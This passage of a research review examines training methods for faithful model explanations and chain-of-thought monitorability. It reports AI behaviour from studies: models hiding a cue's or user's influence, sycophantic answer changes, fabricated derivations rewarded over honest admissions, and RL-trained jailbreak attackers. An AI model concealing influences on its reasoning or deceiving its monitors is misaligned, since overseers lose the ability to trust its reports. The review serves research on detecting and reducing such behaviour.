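On MMLU, CST raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 27 points and VFT raised it by 5. This gap may not be due to negative examples alone, because the two methods also differ in their positive examples. According to Hase and Potts, VFT's rewritten examples come from cases where a cue had influenced the model without its reasoning showing this. A model could fit all of those examples by always claiming to be influenced. CST also trains on cases where the cue made no difference, and its rewriting prompt asks the model to say that the cue did not influence it. These examples rule out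 the "always admit it" rule without any text marked as bad, which may be part of why CST had fewer false positives than VFT as well as higher recall. The comparison also seems to cover only VFT's fine-tuning step, which Turpin and colleagues designed to prepare a model for RL.

Better positive examples sped up training and improved results on unseen cues in another of Hase and Potts's experiments. They compared CST's rewriting with an RL version that sampled eight chains of thought per question and used the same reward without rewriting. Both versions could penalise unfaithful reasoning, so the main difference was where the good examples came from. With rewriting, the G-mean reached 78% in two hours, while RL took more than ten. On unseen cues, rewriting reached 81% and RL levelled off at around 67%. RL also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left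 it almost unchanged at 133.

This is likely because eight samples may contain no admission of a cue's influence for RL to reinforce, whereas rewriting adds one directly. Rewriting worked nearly every time for cues but only 70% to 80% of the time for generic questions, so for those Hase and Potts combined it with 16 samples per question.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

A model's behaviour can drift away from the fixed explanations it trains on. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) found that this drift need not be a problem.

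They asked Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and used its answers to construct explanations. If the model answered A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that its answer would change to B if the hint were removed. They then used SFT to train the model on these explanations while penalising changes in its ordinary answers:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(e \mid q)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

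Here $q$ is a question about the model's behaviour, $e$ is the correct explanation, $x$ is an ordinary question and $p_0$ is the original model. The loss uses a reference model, as DPO does, but contains no rejected explanations.

Before training, the model gave the right explanation less than a fifth of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. Every training explanation described the original model, but after training, the model's explanations matched its own current behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour only 78.5% of the time. When the two models behaved differently, the trained model's explanation matched its own behaviour in 79% of cases. The same pattern appeared when the model explained its moral judgments of Reddit stories (82%) and its refusals (63%). Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling.

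A fresh copy of the original Qwen model, trained to explain the trained model, gave correct explanations only 78.5% of the time, compared with 88% when the trained model explained itself. This rules out the possibility that the trained model had simply become easier to explain.

Guo and colleagues also trained the model to give particular answers to nonsense questions, such as one about classifying a "sorvian crystal specimen", but never to explain those answers. They trained it to explain its answers only on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. It still explained its answers correctly 90.5% of the time for the nonsense questions it was trained on, and 79.8% of the time for new ones. The training data didn't contain these explanations, so the model can't have copied them.

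This weakens the idea that imitation fails because consistency scores change during training. In these experiments, the model's behaviour changed and its explanations changed with it. But the penalty on changes in behaviour was essential. Without it, the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one, and agreement with the original model's behaviour fell to about 54% of questions during training, compared with about 86% with the penalty.

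Such a penalty might not have been enough to make SFT work on ECQA, though. Without the penalty, Guo and colleagues' model could still explain the original model fairly well, whereas the SFT explanations on ECQA scored badly even for the original model's answers.

It is also unclear when coupling happens. Guo and colleagues suggest that it depends on how well the training explanations agree with the model's current behaviour. When they corrupted some of the explanations, coupling appeared with at least 70% agreement and disappeared at 60%. But coupling also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with Qwen on only 53% of examples, although the share of correct explanations fell to 69%. One possible reason is that Llama's differences from Qwen are systematic, while the corrupted explanations were wrong at random and the learning rate in that experiment was higher.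 Guo and colleagues found other evidence against their hypothesis. Higher learning rates made the model drift further from its original behaviour but strengthened the coupling. Coupling did not appear when training could make only small, low-rank changes to the model's parameters.

### Why these explanations suit imitation

The explanations in Guo and colleagues' experiments differ from ordinary ones because each question has exactly one correct reply. Each correct example therefore also shows that every other reply to that question is wrong, which removes the obstacle in Gold's theorem. Suppose $f$ and $g$ are different candidate rules that each assign one reply to every question. Then there is some question $q$ where $f(q) \neq g(q)$, so the single correct example $(q, f(q))$ rules out $g$. One rule's set of examples can never contain another's, so a learner can't get stuck on a rule that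 is too loose.

When a model can choose among only a few replies, raising the probability of the right one must lower the probability of the wrong ones, because the added probability can't come from generic text instead.

The results fit this fairly well. Imitation worked for replies that follow a template and for one-word explanations. CST's gains were large on cues, where the reasoning mainly has to convey one fact, and small on generic questions, where many different explanations could be good or bad.

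*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) extends the approach to a wider range of questions. It gives Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role that answers questions about what the model did or will do as an assistant. The training answers come from the assistant's behaviour. For example, the researchers secretly instruct the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate, and train the observer to identify the trait from the assistant's response. Throughout training, they also keep the assistant's ordinary responses close to the original model's, as Guo and colleagues did.

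The researchers tested the observer on problems it had not trained on, such as judging whether the assistant had flattered a user, lied under pressure or cheated on a coding task. They measured AUROC, the probability that the observer rates a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random innocent case, so guessing would score 0.5. With SFT alone, the observer scored 0.904, compared with 0.776 for questioning the untrained assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's parameters rather than just learning general facts about how Qwen behaves. But all of these tests had two possible answers, and the researchers did not measure the accuracy of the observer's free-form explanations.

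For free-form explanations, a developer first has to find out what caused the behaviour, which is easy when the cause is a planted hint but hard otherwise. The pipeline in *Would this change your answer?* samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts and has a model look for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments with altered prompts to find the cause, and another model judges whether the experiments support the explanation. Each investigation costs $1 to $2, so a training set the size of ECQA's, about 7,600 explanations, would cost roughly $7,600 to $15,200.

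## Does the gain come from contrast, or from training on the model's own samples?

SFT trains on text that is fixed before training starts. In use, a model continues text that it has just written, including its own mistakes, and SFT doesn't teach it what to do after a mistake. This suggests that imitation might fail for a reason unrelated to the lack of negative examples. If so, a developer could do without rejected explanations and correct the model on its own samples.

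### Compounding error

Suppose a car learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain almost no examples of a car near the edge of the road, because a good driver rarely goes there. If the car makes a small error and drifts towards the edge, it has little training for that situation, so its next error is likely to be worse.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple way to see how fast such errors add up. Suppose a learner has probability $\epsilon$ of going wrong at each step and is completely lost after its first error. It makes that error at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and then gets the remaining steps wrong too, so over $T$ steps the expected number of bad steps is

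$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this comes to 4.9 bad steps out of 100 and 18.8 out of 200. If each error spoiled only one step, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The standard bound has the same form. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it, a learner $\pi$ that imitates an expert $\pi^*$ satisfies

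$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps and $\epsilon$ is the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert meets. In some problems the cost really does grow this fast.

Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner acts, and the expert labels each situation the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken. The learner then retrains on everything collected so far, and the process repeats. If the learner's error rate in its own situations is $\epsilon$, the bound becomes

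$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If an expert driver can always get back on course within three steps, $u$ is about 3 and the cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that no learner can beat the quadratic rate without further assumptions, even if it can query the expert while learning. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a later result that DAgger beats that rate when the expert can recover from mistakes. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) extends DAgger's guarantees to the log loss, which SFT uses.

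A language model may not be able to recover in this sense, because it can't delete what it has written. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the usual argument applies unless the model has some way to backtrack. Reasoning models can backtrack by writing that an earlier step was wrong and trying again, but models rarely do this in a short post-hoc explanation. If the first sentence of an explanation cites the wrong reason, the best continuation might be a correction, but a collection of good explanations is unlikely to contain examples of this.

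### Copying the answer to a clean question

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced the off-policy version of consistency training, which trains a model to copy saved responses, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions without hints, then added a hint towards a randomly chosen option and used SFT to train the model to give its original response anyway. The training set had 10,000 such pairs, half of them with a chain of thought, plus 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. They also trained a control model on the same kind of responses, but left the hints out of the prompts.

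Chua and colleagues measured how much more often a model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt pushed it that way. For the kind of hint used in training, the rate fell from 23% to 3%, compared with 16% for the control. Across eight other kinds of bias, it fell from 43% to 27% on average, compared with 38% for the control. Generalisation was uneven. The model's tendency to change a correct answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" fell from 50% to 17%, but its tendency to change its judgment when two options swapped places fell only from 51% to 49%.

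This method trains the model to imitate its own samples, which are collected once, and marks no text as bad. Since the control model was trained on the same kind of responses, most of the improvement must come from pairing them with misleading prompts. On MMLU, the training also reduced the share of responses that gave logically valid reasoning for the hinted wrong answer, from 27.2% to 15.1%. A reader could not detect this fault in a single response.

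However, the model became more faithful by following hints less often rather than by admitting their influence. Among the responses that still followed a user's suggestion, the share that mentioned it fell from 4% to zero.

### Correcting the model on its own attempts

Han and colleagues replaced the saved responses with the model's own current attempts. The model in training is the student, which sees the misleading prompt $\tilde{x}$, and its frozen copy is the teacher, which sees the clean prompt $x$. At each token of the student's response, training compares the two models' log-probabilities:

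$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid \tilde{x}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The average of $\delta_t$ over the student's samples is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, called "reverse" KL because the average is over the model being trained rather than the target. Minimising it makes the student respond to the misleading prompt as the teacher responds to the clean one, without the teacher having to generate any responses.

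The sycophancy experiments used 14,222 pairs of multiple-choice questions, with and without a user's statement in favour of a wrong answer. The share of test answers that agreed with the user's wrong suggestion was:

| | Before training | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8% | 12.0% | 8.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Average | 15.4% | 11.2% | 8.1% |

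These figures understate the effect because a model sometimes picks the suggested answer even without the suggestion. With those cases subtracted, the suggestion changed 9.7% of answers before training, 5.5% after SFT and 2.4% after on-policy training. SFT therefore removed a bit over 40% of the suggestion's influence, and on-policy training removed about 75%.

Han and colleagues also trained models to refuse harmful requests disguised as fiction or role-play. SFT and on-policy training both worked almost perfectly against a fixed set of disguises. The researchers then used RL to train an attacker to find new disguises for each model. The attacker succeeded on 17%, 12% and 0% of requests against the three SFT models, but on no more than about 1% against any on-policy model. In a third task, the teacher's prompt contained a safety fact (for example, that whole cherry tomatoes are dangerous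 for toddlers), and the student had to raise it unprompted. On-policy training did better than SFT on two models and about equally well on the third.

SFT also did more damage to other abilities. After sycophancy training, gpt-oss-20b lost between 15 and 35 points on each of three general benchmarks, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of where it started. Jailbreak training had the most extreme results. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH-500, a set of maths problems, was:

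| | Before training | SFT | On-policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, science | 40.9% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 89.2% | 87.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 57.1% | 16.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 80.8% | 57.4% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, science | 62.6% | 3.5% | 57.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths | 90.6% | 6.8% | 88.4% |

SFT ruined gpt-oss-20b, and on-policy training mostly spared it. But on-policy training wasn't harmless, since Qwen3-8B lost about 20 points on both tests.

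Some of SFT's disadvantage may come from how the runs were set up. In the jailbreak runs, SFT used ten times the learning rate of the on-policy method for all three models. In the sycophancy runs, two of the SFT models trained on 4,998 distinct responses, each reused for several misleading prompts, while the on-policy models wrote four new responses per prompt, or about 57,000 in all. The SFT models also trained only on the paired prompts, without the ordinary instructions that Chua and colleagues had mixed in to protect other abilities.

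### Penalties that nobody labelled

Han and colleagues never mark a response as bad, but their training does push some text down. Consider a single position in a response, where the student gives token $v$ the probability $p_v$ and the teacher gives it $q_v$. The reverse KL divergence and its gradient are

$$\sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v} \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_v p_v \log\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_v.$$

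The product rule also produces the term $\sum_v p_v \nabla_\theta \log p_v$, but this is always zero. Since training moves against the gradient, a token that the student samples gets the weight

$$\log\frac{q_v}{p_v} = -\delta_t.$$

This is negative whenever the student gives the token a higher probability than the teacher does, so each such token is a negative example even though nobody labelled it.

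In the question about inflation and savings, suppose the misleading line leads the student to give C a probability of 0.6 and the correct answer, D, 0.3, while the teacher gives C 0.1 and D 0.8. The sampled token then gets a weight of −1.79 if the student picks C and +0.98 if it picks D.

SFT contains a milder version of the same penalty. Averaged over many teacher responses, its update at this position is $\sum_v q_v \nabla_\theta \log p_v$. Subtracting the term that equals zero gives

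$$\sum_v p_v\left(\frac{q_v}{p_v} - 1\right)\nabla_\theta \log p_v,$$

which is the update from training on the student's samples with weights of $q_v/p_v - 1$. For C the weight is −0.83 and for D it is +1.67. The signs always match those of the on-policy method, but SFT's weight can never fall below −1, while the logarithm has no lower limit. If the teacher gave C a probability of only 0.001, SFT's weight would be about −1 and the on-policy weight −6.4.

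Swamy and colleagues apply the same identity to SPIN, a method that treats human-written text as the chosen response and the model's own sample as the rejected one. They prove that if SPIN's loss is linear instead of logistic, its average update is exactly that of SFT on the human text. Penalising the model's samples adds nothing on average, because SFT already penalises them implicitly.

So at any one position, the two kinds of consistency training push in broadly similar directions. They differ more in which positions they train on. SFT always starts from text that the teacher wrote, so it has no example of how to continue once the student has written half an argument for C. The on-policy method scores every token of that argument. This is the same fix that DAgger uses, with the frozen model as the expert, but the on-policy method also brings the harsher penalties. To separate the effect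 of the student's own text from that of the penalties, one could let the student write the text and then train it at each position towards the teacher's full distribution, as SFT would. This would limit the penalties.

The penalties also have a drawback for explanations. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the student writes that the user is confident about option D and so probably wants that answer. This is an honest account of a bad influence. But the teacher's input doesn't include the user's remark, so the teacher would assign those words a very low probability, and training makes the student less likely to produce them. If some of the influence remains after training, the model may be less likely to disclose it. The reported measures of sycophancy are based on final answers, so they would not detect this.

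### Attempts to separate the two

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh et al., 2024) classifies training methods by whether they sample from the current model and whether they lower the probability of any responses. In some of its tests, the goal was a response of a certain length. When the goal was the shortest possible response, which the original model rarely wrote, DPO beat SFT trained on the preferred responses, and DPO on freshly sampled pairs did best. All the methods did about equally well when the goal was a length close to the average. SFT on preferred responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones, which is another case of spillover.

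In Tajwar and colleagues' theory, training on fresh samples and training on negative examples can each lead a model to concentrate its probability on a few responses. Lambert explains that SFT corresponds to forward KL, which averages over the target distribution, and RL to reverse KL, which averages over the model's own. Forward KL penalises a model for missing any of the good responses, so the model spreads its probability across them. Reverse KL mainly penalises it for writing bad responses, so it can settle on a few good ones. Tajwar and colleagues prove that on-policy methods minimise a form of reverse KL even without explicit negative examples, and that contrastive training on fixed data also tends to concentrate probability on a few responses. A model that has to justify an answer needs only one good explanation, so concentrating probability may suit the task.

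This account doesn't predict the failure on ECQA, though. The chosen explanations there were the best of five ordinary samples, so they were not rare, and Tajwar and colleagues found that plain imitation can be enough in that situation.

Swamy and colleagues used contrastive training in both arms of their experiment and varied only the source of the samples. They trained models to summarise text with DPO, either on a fixed set of preference pairs or on new samples ranked by a reward model. The reward model had learned from the same fixed pairs, so the new samples added no information about human preferences. Training on new samples still raised the win rate by 10 to 12 points with the same optimiser and settings, although in theory the two methods should produce equally good models under idealised assumptions.

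Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A model can learn to judge from limited data, and then search only among outputs that score well. In line with this, the advantage nearly vanished for two-word summaries, which are about as easy to write as to judge. It also vanished when the score was word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge can't compute without knowing the reference.

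Explanation consistency resembles that last case in that a judge who reads only the explanation can't score it without knowing how the model decides. But a developer can use feature attribution or changed questions instead of a learned judge, and measuring each new explanation this way adds information. On-policy training could therefore help with explanations for a reason that was absent from Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

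The most direct attempt to separate the two factors comes from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions in four ways:

| | No explicit negatives | Explicit negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | SFT | SimPO, a contrastive method like DPO |
| Fresh samples | RL on correct answers only | GRPO |

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much each method taught the model with how much it made the model forget. The two methods that used fresh samples from the model behaved alike, and so did the two that used fixed text. They conclude that on-policy data, rather than negative examples, explains why RL causes less forgetting. Lai and colleagues, working at the same time, attributed this to the negative examples.

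The design separates the factors less cleanly than the table suggests. With rewards of 0 and 1, RL that trains only on correct answers pushes the model in the same average direction on each prompt as GRPO, so it had implicit negatives even though none were labelled. The fixed negatives also came from another model, unlike those in the studies of explanations. Still, the result is good evidence that a developer with fresh samples doesn't need to add explicit penalties to limit forgetting.

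Fresh samples may not be essential either. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained and original models on the new task predicted forgetting. In a small image-labelling task with many equally correct solutions, they worked out which solution was closest to the original model and used it as fixed labels for SFT. This caused even less forgetting than RL.

### Did SFT stop too early?

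Han and colleagues attribute SFT's weakness partly to memorisation, citing a 2025 paper by Chu and colleagues whose title begins "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes". That paper compared SFT and RL on synthetic tasks, and its title became a common summary of how they differ.

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some of these failures come from stopping training too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base only on maths, using 20,480 solutions with long chains of thought. After one epoch, maths had improved a lot, but other abilities had improved little or got worse, as earlier studies had found. With further training, performance outside maths recovered and then passed its starting level. After eight epochs, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%.

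Repetition seems to have mattered. With training fixed at 640 steps, eight passes over 2,500 solutions gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over all 20,480 gave 46.8%. The recovery also depended on good data and a capable model. Low-quality solutions hurt performance in many areas, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful habits, such as checking and backtracking. Even the successful models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

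A larger model wrote these solutions, so they were fully off-policy, and SFT still generalised, which is evidence against the idea that imitating fixed text must fail. Longer training might also have narrowed the gap in Han and colleagues' sycophancy results, because their SFT models trained on long reasoning for a single epoch, which is when Ren and colleagues saw performance dip. But Ren and colleagues started from models with no post-training, and a post-trained model may not recover in the same way. Early stopping is also a poor explanation for the damage in the jailbreak runs, where SFT made five to nine passes over only 100 harmful requests.

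On ECQA, SFT ran for ten epochs on short explanations, so stopping too early is an unlikely cause there too.

### Samples collected once

In the two direct comparisons, by Admoni and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, the SFT models learned to copy explanations that the original model had written, and the DPO models learned by comparing them. This text was close to on-policy at the start of training, so a mismatch with the model's own writing can't have been the main problem at first. The rejected explanations came from the same fixed collection, so both methods used off-policy text, and that alone can't explain why DPO did better than SFT.

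The samples became outdated as the models changed, and this may have hurt SFT more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT on samples from the initial model alone caused severe forgetting, while SFT on more recent samples, such as those collected at the start of each epoch, can reduce it. The fall in consistency on ECQA looks a little like forgetting, because the model lost some of the consistency it already had. DPO's samples also became outdated, but its high $\beta$ probably kept the model close to the original.

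On this account, the important difference on ECQA was how far each method moved the model, rather than contrast or fresh samples. A developer could check this with little compute by measuring the KL divergence of the SFT and DPO models from the original on the test questions. If SFT had moved the model much further, the next step would be to adapt Shenfeld and colleagues' four-way experiment to score consistency. The four conditions would use explanations sampled either once or throughout training, with or without rejected ones.

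## Does reinforcement learning make reasoning agree with answers?

GRPO supplies both fresh samples and negative examples, but the reward usually depends only on the final answer. A response with a wrong answer may still contain reasoning that consistently led to that answer.

Suppose a model reasons about a question with two options and then picks one, with these results:

| Reasoning points to | Answer given | Share of responses | Reward |
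|---|---|---:|---:|
| Right option | Right | 0.50 | 1 |
| Wrong option | Right | 0.10 | 1 |
| Right option | Wrong | 0.05 | 0 |
| Wrong option | Wrong | 0.35 | 0 |

The reasoning agrees with the answer in 85% of responses. It also agrees in seven out of eight negative examples, because most wrong answers follow from wrong reasoning.

As in the derivation of DPO, the best model for RL with a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. When $\beta$ is small, the wrong answers almost disappear and the right ones keep their proportions of 0.50 to 0.10. This gives

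$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{agree}) = P_{\text{before}}(\text{agree} \mid \text{right answer}),$$

which is 83%. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 100%, while agreement has fallen slightly. If the first two shares had been 0.58 and 0.02 instead, agreement would have risen from 93% to 97%. So a reward for answers can move agreement in either direction, depending on how often the model gets the right answer in spite of its reasoning.

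### Accuracy rises and agreement falls

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, found a decline in agreement between reasoning and answers in models that answer questions about images. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and in some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. A response earned 0.1 for following the required format and 1 if its answer was also right. Another language model then judged whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer.

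Accuracy rose during training, but the share of responses whose reasoning was both correct and consistent with the answer generally fell. In the example above, that share can only rise, from 0.50 to 0.83. Training must therefore have done more than select among the responses the model already gave. One possible cause is that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. When a model reasons wrongly and then answers rightly, the update also makes the wrong reasoning more likely.

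Questions about images may make disagreement between reasoning and answers more likely, because a model can often answer them without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suppressed the reasoning of ViGoRL-Spatial, which other researchers had trained with RL from the same starting model, and its accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points on all five benchmarks. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, rewarding the answer does little to make the two agree.

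In one run with more varied training data, 40% of the spatial and counting questions came with either a caption or an opening line of reasoning, which was right half the time. This made the model much better at resisting misleading captions, but its reasoning still became less consistent with its answers. The reward was the same whether the model openly corrected a false opening line or silently ignored it.

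The results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between datasets, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But the decline probably isn't peculiar to one training run. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues report in *Faithful GRPO* that reasoning and answers often contradicted each other across seven spatial benchmarks, both in their own models and in others trained with RL. The problem doesn't seem inevitable, since the reasoning of four closed models from OpenAI and Google matched their answers much more often, although their training methods aren't public.

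Such agreement is also a fairly weak property, since a reader can check it from one response and it doesn't show that the model used its reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separately measures how much the reasoning affects the answer and whether a verifier could reach a clear answer from the reasoning alone. Its conclusion that outcome rewards guarantee neither rests on experiments with Qwen2.5 models.

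### Monitorability without training for it

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) report a more encouraging result from the same kind of reward. They trained two small text models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for 800 steps on maths, code, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. They rewarded only right answers and correct formatting.

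They then put hints in the prompts and had another model, the monitor, read the reasoning to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. Their score is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used, so it is high only if the monitor can tell influenced answers from uninfluenced ones. Averaged over both models and several kinds of test, the gains were:

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
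|---|---:|---:|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because the first column takes the best score in the first 300 steps, so a score that merely fluctuated would also show an early gain and then little further change. The larger gains seem too big to come from fluctuation alone, but the 0.06 gain for science might. On Qwen3-4B, training on science lowered the score slightly on science questions and substantially on code.

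Instruction-following data helped most consistently. Xiong and colleagues think this is because these tasks require a model to satisfy strict constraints. When they trained the DeepSeek model on the other three kinds of data for 600 steps and then on instruction-following for another 600, its peak score was 0.57, compared with 0.50 when it trained on all four kinds at once. However, the two-stage run was 50% longer, so the order of the data may not explain all of the improvement.

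The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The DeepSeek model's average score was 0.39 after training on maths problems it usually solved, and 0.21 after training on problems it solved at most half the time. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of rewards on hard problems. Another possibility is that right answers to hard problems more often come from luck or a hint than from the stated reasoning, so rewarding them reinforces the wrong reasoning.

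### Why the two results differ

The two studies used different models and different data. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long chains of thought, whereas the vision model was an ordinary instruction-tuned one. Maths and code problems usually take several steps, so a model that reasons wrongly will seldom reach the right answer, but a model can often tell which object is on the left directly from the image.

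A model could also improve on Xiong and colleagues' measure while getting worse on Zhao and colleagues', because the two capture different things. If a response argues for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, it passes the agreement test, but the monitor may miss the hint's influence. If it instead discusses the hint, rejects it and still gives the hinted answer, it fails the agreement test, though the monitor may well catch the influence.

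The monitor's score also doesn't show that answers came to depend more on the reasoning. The gains came with less varied outputs and more attention to the prompt, and Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". They tested dependence more directly by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning to see whether the answer followed. For Qwen3-4B, this measure and the monitor's score usually rose and fell together, but for the DeepSeek model the relationship varied between tasks. Running both studies' measures on the same checkpoints would show how much of their disagreement comes from measurement.

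### What imitation contributes before RL

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that two models can earn the same reward with very different reasoning. They trained both models with GRPO on eight maths problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached nearly its highest training reward in 55 steps, and its accuracy on a standard maths test rose by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach that stage and gained 29.7 points. A judge model found that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers much less often than Qwen's did. Llama seems to have memorised the answers and written reasoning to go with them.

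Llama learned false answers almost as readily as correct ones. When Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct answers in a larger training set with the model's own most common mistakes, its training reward on maths stayed about the same, whatever share they replaced.

They then tested whether SFT before RL could help. They trained one copy of the base Llama-3.2-3B model on full reasoning traces for 43,500 maths problems and another on only the final solutions to the same problems, then trained both with GRPO. The copy trained on reasoning traces more often gave reasoning that supported its answer. This happened most often when the model had first been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

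This SFT used only traces that had reached the right answer, with no negative examples. The result is some evidence that imitation can create a link between reasoning and answers that an answer-only reward does not. But Rahman and colleagues measured the link during RL rather than before it, so SFT may have created the link directly or only made RL more likely to strengthen it. The traces also contained nearly four times as many tokens as the solutions, and the judge could tell from a single response whether the reasoning agreed with the answer.

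### When the honest response is the rejected one

Preference training has a similar weakness if the judge sees only the text. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct maths problems and told it not to use the solutions in an accompanying "math book". The model was 18.1 percentage points more accurate when the book contained the right solution than when it contained an unrelated one, but the share of responses that admitted using the book differed by only 1.6 points. In a second task, the model chose a pronoun for a sentence about someone's profession and was told not to rely on stereotypes.

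Ferreira and colleagues sampled ten responses to each question and scored them with a reward model, used in place of a human judge. They ran DPO with the highest-scoring response as the chosen example and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. On the maths problems, the reward model gave correct answers lower scores, on average, when the reasoning included an admission of using the book. DPO could therefore use a response with an honest admission as the negative example and one with a plausible but false derivation as the positive example.

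A little algebra shows the incentive. Suppose a preferred answer is worth 1, admitting the use of the book costs $k$, and the book raises the chance of a preferred answer from $p$ to $q$. The expected rewards are

$$\text{use and hide: } q, \qquad \text{use and admit: } q-k, \qquad \text{do not use: } p.$$

Hiding a violation earns the most reward for any positive $k$. The reward model cannot detect a violation that the response leaves out, so a stronger penalty for breaking the rule only lowers the reward for admitting a violation.

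To fix this, Ferreira and colleagues run the model again without the cue. If the preferred answer appears only when the cue is present, they add a statement to the response that the model used the cue, and the reward model scores the extended response. The reward for using the book and hiding it is then also $q-k$, so avoiding the book is best if $k$ is greater than $q-p$.

They counted a response as unfaithful if it gave the preferred answer only with the cue present and did not mention it. The percentages of unfaithful responses, with two different reward models, were:

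| | Maths, 8B reward model | Maths, 27B reward model | Pronouns, 8B reward model | Pronouns, 27B reward model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 24.8 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 25.7 | 27.2 | 13.2 | 20.8 |
| DPO with the added admission | 22.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 12.3 |

Ordinary DPO was clearly harmful in only one of these four cases. The effect on maths was larger when Ferreira and colleagues took the most common answer from 16 samples. Unfaithful responses rose from 27% to 34% after ordinary DPO, and to about 32% even with the remedy.

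The remedy worked better for pronouns, which fits the algebra. The profession had changed the model's choices by only 4.8 points before training, so the incentive to use it was smaller than with the math book. Because the remedy adds the same admission whether or not the response already contains one, it discourages use of the cue and removes the advantage of hiding it, but gives no extra reward for honesty. It also requires the developer to know which cue to remove.

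### Rewarding the reasoning

The obvious next step is to include the reasoning in the reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* proposes turning existing faithfulness measures into RL objectives. Hase and Potts had some success when they based the reward on whether an observer could predict the model's answer to a changed question, although rewriting the reasoning worked faster and better. Simpler rewards have been less successful.

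Zhao and colleagues changed their reward to credit an answer only if it was correct and the reasoning consistently supported it. This helped keep reasoning and answers in agreement. But when they combined this reward with the captions and opening lines, the model learned the shortcut of following the correct ones instead of learning to tell correct from incorrect.

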